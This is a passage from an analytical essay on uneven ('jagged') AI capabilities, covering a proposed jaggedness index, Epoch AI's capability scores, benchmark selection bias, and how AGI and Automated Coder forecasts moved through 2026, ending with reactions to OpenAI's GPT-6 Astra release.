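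That assumption is highly uncertain. These networks had about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos trained only three per condition. Some networks failed even when they received perfect sums, for reasons Tsiokos could not identify. The experiment shows that several faults can produce jagged performance, but not which of them matter in a model like GPT-6 Astra.

### The jaggedness index

Knowing the causes of unevenness doesn't tell us whether it is shrinking, which requires a way to measure it. The index proposed by Morris and colleagues puts every test on a human scale. If *x*ᵢ is a model's result on task *i*, and people have a mean of *μ*ᵢ and a standard deviation of *σ*ᵢ, the model's score is

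*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ.

A score of 2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the average person. Scores above a limit *C* count as *C*, and scores below −*C* count as −*C*. Morris and colleagues use 3 as an example. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z*′ᵢ across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ (*z*′ᵢ − mean of *z*′)² ).

The index ranges from 0 to *C*. It is 0 for a system that is equally far above or below people at everything, so readers also need to consider the system's overall level. The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

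| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the scores. That distance was 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the standard deviation fell from about 1.50 to 0.91. The profile became smoother because the visual score rose by 1.49 standard deviations and the mathematics score by 0.30. Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of the *gains*, so they would call the same step uneven.

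Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks can't support a conclusion about the whole profile. If a third test had put both models one standard deviation below people, the index would have fallen only from 1.41 to 1.35. The human baselines also differ, because the people who take the mathematics contest are a much more select group than those who try the puzzles.

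The tests' maximum scores also push the index down. The mathematics contest has 15 questions, so nobody can score above 2.50 on the human scale. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 2.29, while its visual score could still rise by more than one standard deviation. Almost any further progress on these two tests would therefore make the profile look smoother, regardless of how the underlying abilities changed. Perfect scores on both would give an index of 0.47, which would reflect only the difference between the tests' maximum scores.

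Clipping has a similar effect. Morris and colleagues need some limit because a task that people can't do at all would otherwise give an infinite score. Suppose a model scores 6 on one task and −1 on another, and its successor scores 12 and 2. The gap grows from 7 to 10, but with a limit of 3, the clipped scores go from 3 and −1 to 3 and 2, and the index falls from 2 to 0.5. Once every score is above 3, the index is zero, even if one ability is at 4 and another at 40.

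This is reasonable for deciding whether AI has reached human level, because differences far above the human range don't affect the answer. But it would mislead someone studying which kinds of work AI will transform most. A falling index can mean that AI's abilities are converging, or only that they are all rising above the human range.

### Weak spots can rise, converge or move

People who say that AI is getting smoother may mean that its weakest abilities are improving, that the gap between its strong and weak abilities is narrowing, or both. It is also possible that developers fix one weakness and another then limits performance. The invented profiles below, measured in human standard deviations, show how these changes can occur separately.

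| | Maths | Writing | Learning | Vision | Floor | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting profile | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1.19 |
| Everything rises equally | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Only the weak abilities rise | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Only vision rises | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.89 |

The second and third rows have the same floor, so both systems have reached the average person on all four abilities. A milestone that requires human-level performance at everything depends on the floor, so AI can reach it without the spread narrowing. A narrower spread would bring the dates for different definitions closer together. In the last row, vision has improved by two standard deviations and the index has fallen by a quarter, but the system still can't do a job that needs all four abilities until its learning improves.

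Plenty of evidence shows that models improve at particular weak spots. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 and at finding the right place on a screen. It is much harder to establish whether the gap between strong and weak abilities is narrowing, because few results compare many abilities with human performance at more than one date. *A Definition of AGI* comes close by using a fixed list of abilities, and GPT-5's scores on that list in 2025 were very uneven. Scoring late-2026 models on the same list would test all three claims at once.

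### What Epoch AI's scores can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more tests than the Gemini example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, a model of capability *C* should get the following score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

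The slope α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit finds the values that best reproduce the known results, and Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. When the index launched, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would double the horizon about every 4.3 months, a little slower than METR's latest estimate.

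Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall. The domain scores are good for comparing companies, and they show Claude's strength in software, for example. But they can't show whether AI ability is becoming more even, because Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same pace as the overall index, which removes any long-term difference in how fast the domains improve.

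The scores also compare models with one another, not with people. If every model were excellent at mathematics and very poor at vision, each could still have the same score in both, and its profile would look smooth.

A related question is whether AI has something like the general factor *g* that many psychologists find in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. This sum, the first component, captured about half the variance. The benchmarks with the largest weights all had positive ones, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks.

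The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at using a computer and completing office tasks but poorly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and a colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's success in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

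In the deep world, a neglected ability should improve along with the rest, but in the contingent world somebody has to pay for each improvement, so abilities that few customers ask for could stay poor for years. To tell which world we are in, Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contained.

AI could be jagged even with a perfect general factor. Suppose three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 human standard deviations in mathematics and −2, −1 and 0 in vision. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, yet the jaggedness index is 1.5 for every model. Correlated scores are evidence that abilities rise together, which supports the simple rule for gaps between dates because that rule assumes equal growth rates, but the correlation doesn't measure how far apart the abilities are.

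Part of the correlation may also come from pooling models of different ages. Newer models beat older ones on most tests, so even unrelated abilities would look correlated in a dataset that covers several years. Comparing models released in the same few months would be a better test of the deep view, though it would leave far fewer results to analyse.

### Tests built from failures

Benchmarks are a biased record of AI's weaknesses because researchers write them with current models in mind. A test that every model passes is little use for comparing them, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly. The essay *General capability* argues more broadly that benchmarks are largely products of the models they measure.

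Suppose AI fails 200 of every 1,000 everyday questions one year and 20 the next. A researcher who wants 100 failures for a new test would have to try about 500 questions in the first year and 5,000 in the second. Both tests would consist entirely of absurd mistakes, even though the failure rate had fallen by 90%. The makers of such tests could help forecasters by publishing how many questions they tried, which would reveal the progress.

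Old weaknesses become harder to see when developers stop reporting tests for them. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had a language model sort the benchmarks by the most advanced mental function each one tests. GPT-4's launch in 2023 had included several tests of basic functions such as understanding language, but the later launches included almost none. Because each launch table shows mostly difficult tests, a reader comparing them could easily miss how many problems had been solved, and would also miss any basic ability that had remained unreliable.

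Reusing a test built from a model's failures can create the opposite bias. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, and a researcher keeps the 500 or so that it gets wrong. On a second attempt, the unchanged model will get about half of them right. Part of any later improvement on such a test is therefore due to chance. Developers may also train on the published questions, which could fix those mistakes without improving the underlying ability.

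A list of tasks chosen without regard to which tasks AI fails at would avoid both problems. The MIT survey of O*NET tasks comes closest, despite its screening. Up to August 2025, its models improved about equally on short and long tasks, so performance on long tasks did not catch up.

### Whether AI will repair its own weak spots

Some people expect jaggedness to disappear once AI can automate AI research because, as Toner describes their view, such a system can make itself good at whatever it is bad at. She doesn't think this is obviously wrong, and she accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. But she argues that weak spots could last long enough to matter, partly because some tasks are hard to score.

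Ability is also uneven because some work depends on knowledge that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. But Toner's colleague at Georgetown, who manages her centre's finances, has to use several awkward web portals, know which guidance documents are out of date, and work out whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. An AI system built to handle this would probably be little use at another university.

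Toner also points to opponents as a cause of unevenness. Nobody is trying to sabotage the AI a scientist uses in a laboratory, but a system that deals with the public may encounter malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and a military system has an enemy with strong reasons to deceive it. The same model could be reliable enough for the scientist but too unreliable for the army to use.

Her last category is physical work, which affects more "remote" jobs than it may seem. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds parts for his experiments. A senior scientist could advise him remotely by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of handling equipment, and Toner doubts that an AI without such experience would advise him well.

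A system that could learn on the job would weaken some of these arguments more than others. The finance manager was once new and learned the portals by using them and asking colleagues. An AI that remembered its mistakes could do the same, and copies of it could share what they learned about each university. Learning would help less against opponents, because they also learn. For laboratory work, the system would also need a body, or a lot of data from people and robots that have one.

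Current systems are not yet good at this kind of learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and its July results suggested that models struggle to do so. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, learned ARC-AGI-3's games quickly. But learning those small games is a much smaller problem than learning a job over several months, and the model kept what it had learned in notes and saved reasoning, with no lasting change to its network.

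Self-repair also depends on abilities that are weak. A system has to detect its own failures, but Gemini attributed its own bad clicks to the website. The system then needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, which is hard to build for summer plans or literature courses. Tsiokos's results also point to a risk that training on the new task will damage other abilities.

Customers can supply part of what is missing by complaining to developers, and AI that speeds up research helps developers respond sooner. Visual mistakes seem well suited to this kind of repair, since a program can generate millions of pictures of signs and bookshelves with known correct answers. If the self-repair view is right, visual mistakes should become rare soon after AI takes over most AI research. Toner's view would gain support if those mistakes vanished but models still needed a person to tell them that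 a course was dull or that a finance rule was out of date.

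## Forecasts, surveys and declarations that name one milestone

In autumn 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Jaggedness can't directly explain the gap, because both dates depend on the last thing AI learns to do.

The question format had a large effect on the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the milestone about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally.

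The survey also asked 1,714 people the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. Before answering, the occupations group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they expected machines to take over among the last. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may forecast the date for that job, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a fairly typical task. This reminder would hardly matter if AI were equally good at everything, so jaggedness may have affected the forecasts indirectly.

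The accuracy of a forecast for "every task" depends on the forecaster's idea of which task will come last, and the researchers were not very good at guessing this. The jobs they named as last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years but to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that less than three years later, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it.

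An older survey gives a better estimate of how much the choice of threshold matters. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so the rise from 90% to 99% takes as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. By these forecasts, AI passes half of all tasks in about 2026 and reaches 99% in 2068, which puts "most tasks" and "nearly all tasks" about 42 years apart.

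Forecast dates have since moved earlier. The date by which AI was expected to be able to do every task moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. By December 2025, a combination of forecasting markets gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a survey that the economist Basil Halperin helped run, covering groups from the general public to AI researchers. Most expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to economic growth.

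### A milestone for coding alone

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. The forecast behind the story is about a "superhuman coder", which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines unusually precisely. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

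The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not choosing which experiment to run. It therefore leaves out much of the judgement that models lacked in METR's tests, and every weakness unrelated to code.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% reliability. They started from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, but disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised this to ten years for METR's tests because the tests are easier and METR's testers are not the best engineers. That 20-fold allowance is not far from the 33-fold gap that Naam later calculated for OpenAI.

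They also considered that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what these assumptions imply for a 2,000-hour working year, before any adjustment for cost, unreleased models or AI's help with research.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
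| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | December 2028 |

The disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight if doubling times shrink. In the shrinking case, even an unlimited horizon arrives after 45 months, because 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … adds up to 45. Lifland thought the two patterns equally likely. Although the milestone was clear, the forecast depended on which pattern held, and nobody could check that in 2025.

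Their other method deals with jaggedness more directly. It starts from the point when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research problems, and adds time for each weakness that would remain. The figures below are median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch is a forecasting company.

| Remaining weakness | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
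| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests to check against | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. Task length accounts for 42% of Lifland's total and 17% of FutureSearch's, so a forecaster who only extended METR's trend would have missed most of the delay that either expected. FutureSearch's largest item is work without external feedback, and models also did badly at this in METR's tests of judgement.

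Adding the months together assumes that developers close the gaps one after another. The total would be too long if they worked on several at once, and too short if closing the known gaps revealed more new ones than the last row allows for.

### How the dates moved

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033, after allowing for factors outside both methods. In December, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did. With Lifland's estimates, the change was five years. Two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before it could fully automate coding, and about one each came from new estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power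 to run experiments. Most of the change came from better modelling, including the correction of a programming error, rather than from new evidence about AI progress.

The new model's first milestone was the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition suits a jagged system because enough strength at some coding tasks can make up for weakness at others. On a similar question about research, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents.

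In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Part of the change in his forecast came from this lower requirement, which alone would bring the date forward by about six months at a constant four months per doubling.

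By August, the team wanted to depend less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is *U* now, the Automated Coder needs *U*\*, and *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then the wait is

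*D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which together give 21 months, or May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32 adds less than four months, so the exact requirement matters much less than it did with time horizons.

The present level of uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure. The upper figure in METR's experiment with software developers was 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The formula for August gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. METR thought its figures were too low because some developers expected AI to help them a great deal and so refused to take part or withheld tasks (*Progress Report*, 2026). Anthropic's figure is probably too high, since employees may overestimate how much faster they work.

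The AI Futures Project's full model also represents uneven coding ability. It has a setting for whether AI becomes able to do almost all coding tasks at about the same level of capability or a long tail of difficult ones remains. The setting represents the same gap between the easiest and hardest tasks as in the task-based models, applied to one occupation.

In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The three had agreed on a definition and built the model together, yet their medians spanned 26 months. Their individual uncertainty was larger still, with Lifland's 80% range running from June 2027 to October 2070.

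### The November revision

The team revised its forecasts again three months later, after METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the assessment to mean that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

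All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder. To reach it, AI researchers working without people would have to be good enough that an AI company would prefer them to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about the end of 2028.

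Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from running the full model and keeping only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

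Several of the methods rely on METR's uncertain estimate or on other data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This milestone is much broader, but on this view it could follow the automation of AI research within months. For that to happen, AI researchers would have to find and fix AI's weak spots very quickly, including those in work that is hard to score. When the AI Futures Project introduced the model, it described its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. Someone who shares Toner's doubts about AI fixing its own weak spots could accept the date for AI research and still expect the broader milestone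 years later.

### "The AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing that day with those words. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Nvidia made the chips used to train Astra.

Neither of them gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society points out. Roytburg reports that when Huang declared AGI on a podcast in March, he defined it as the ability to create a company worth a billion dollars. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he also cited the popularity of AI agents. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, and the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build one remained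 hypothetical until somebody did it.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Astra's repeated mistake about the gaps on a bookshelf is roughly the kind of failure he described.

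Researchers who had used the term for decades disagreed as well. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate, so on his view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people while reading far less, which current models don't do. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. The three could agree on all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

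The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. Its evidence on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, came from earlier GPT models. Astra had not been tested directly on several other proposed abilities. The Society also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because a stronger internal model had produced it. Combining the best results of several systems would give a smoother profile than any one of them has.

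The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, at odds of 10 to 1. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was optimistic about AI progress. They agreed that success on at least eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-quality screenplay. In remarks quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

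| Definition or test | Evidence in September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general language model (Agüera y Arcas) | Models from 2023 already qualified | Met |
| Learning new games as efficiently as people (ARC-AGI-3) | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Met in OpenAI's setup only, and not a test of AGI |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers professional work | Not shown |
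| Every human cognitive capability (Hassabis) | Wrong three times about space on a bookshelf | Failed |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No known success | Not met |
| Ten cognitive abilities at the level of a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Untested on Astra |
| Creating a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | No known example | Untested |

The evidence supports calling Astra AGI on the loosest definition, which its predecessors had met three years earlier, but not on OpenAI's own definition. AutomationBench doesn't measure physical work, and success rates on complete freelance projects were far below half, although those results came from other models.

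The list of ten tasks has the opposite problem. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that very few people can write a Pulitzer-quality book or make a Nobel-quality discovery, so an AI that did such things would be closer to superintelligence. Forrester makes a similar complaint and notes that Marcus had also helped develop *A Definition of AGI*. Because the rule allows only two failures, a system that could do everything an ordinary educated person does might still fall short. Marcus's "none" also depends on who judges. Astra learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3 very efficiently, and the bet's video-game task requires the same kind of ability on a larger scale.

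Of the definitions in the table, *A Definition of AGI* is the most useful for measuring how far models are from AGI because it gives a score, not just a yes or no. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, a gain of about one percentage point a month. At that rate, a model released in September 2026 would score about 70%, and one released in early 2029 would reach 100%. This projection is weak evidence because it relies on only two scores, and GPT-5's weakest abilities, such as storing long-term memories, may not improve at the average rate.

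Investors reacted as though little had changed. When American markets reopened after a holiday weekend, Nvidia fell 2%, although CoreWeave, which is more dependent on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin considers share prices a poor measure because so many other things affect them. He prefers real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, and which barely moved after Astra. Roytburg also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average of just over 0.1 percentage points when companies released major models. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that an announcement of AGI gives businesses nothing to act on.

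### Which dates could be checked

OpenAI and Microsoft found it awkward to tie commercial rights to a declaration of AGI. Under their original agreement, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, and agreed that its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end by 2030 at the latest. The panel made it harder for either company to declare AGI in its own interest, but the experts would still have to agree on what the term meant. The companies avoided that problem for the product rights by setting a fixed end date.

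More specific predictions are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario has AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

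The scenario's political and social predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects, but this did not appear to have happened by August. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and the forecasters wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published the numbers in advance, so others can repeat the grading.

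Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and Todd counts his own forecasts as too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

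Todd could score these forecasts because, unlike Brockman's "AGI era", they specified which capabilities would arrive by which dates. Narrow definitions have not made the future much easier to predict, as the 26-month gap between the August medians shows, but they have let forecasters measure their errors and correct the next forecast.

A narrow milestone can be hard to date if its definition leaves something out. ARC-AGI-3 tests a single kind of learning, yet when AI matched people depends on whether the model may keep its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is fairly specific, but people disagreed about whether the company had crossed it or was about to. Those disputes concern a few months or a stated choice of setup, whereas the definitions applied to Astra in September put AGI anywhere from three years in the past to an unknown future date.

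The Automated Coder has a practical advantage over both, because a company can measure how close the milestone is. Managers could say every quarter what percentage of their engineers they would give up to keep using AI for coding. That percentage would rise towards 100 as the milestone approached, and a forecaster would not have to guess which time horizon or benchmark score corresponds to it.
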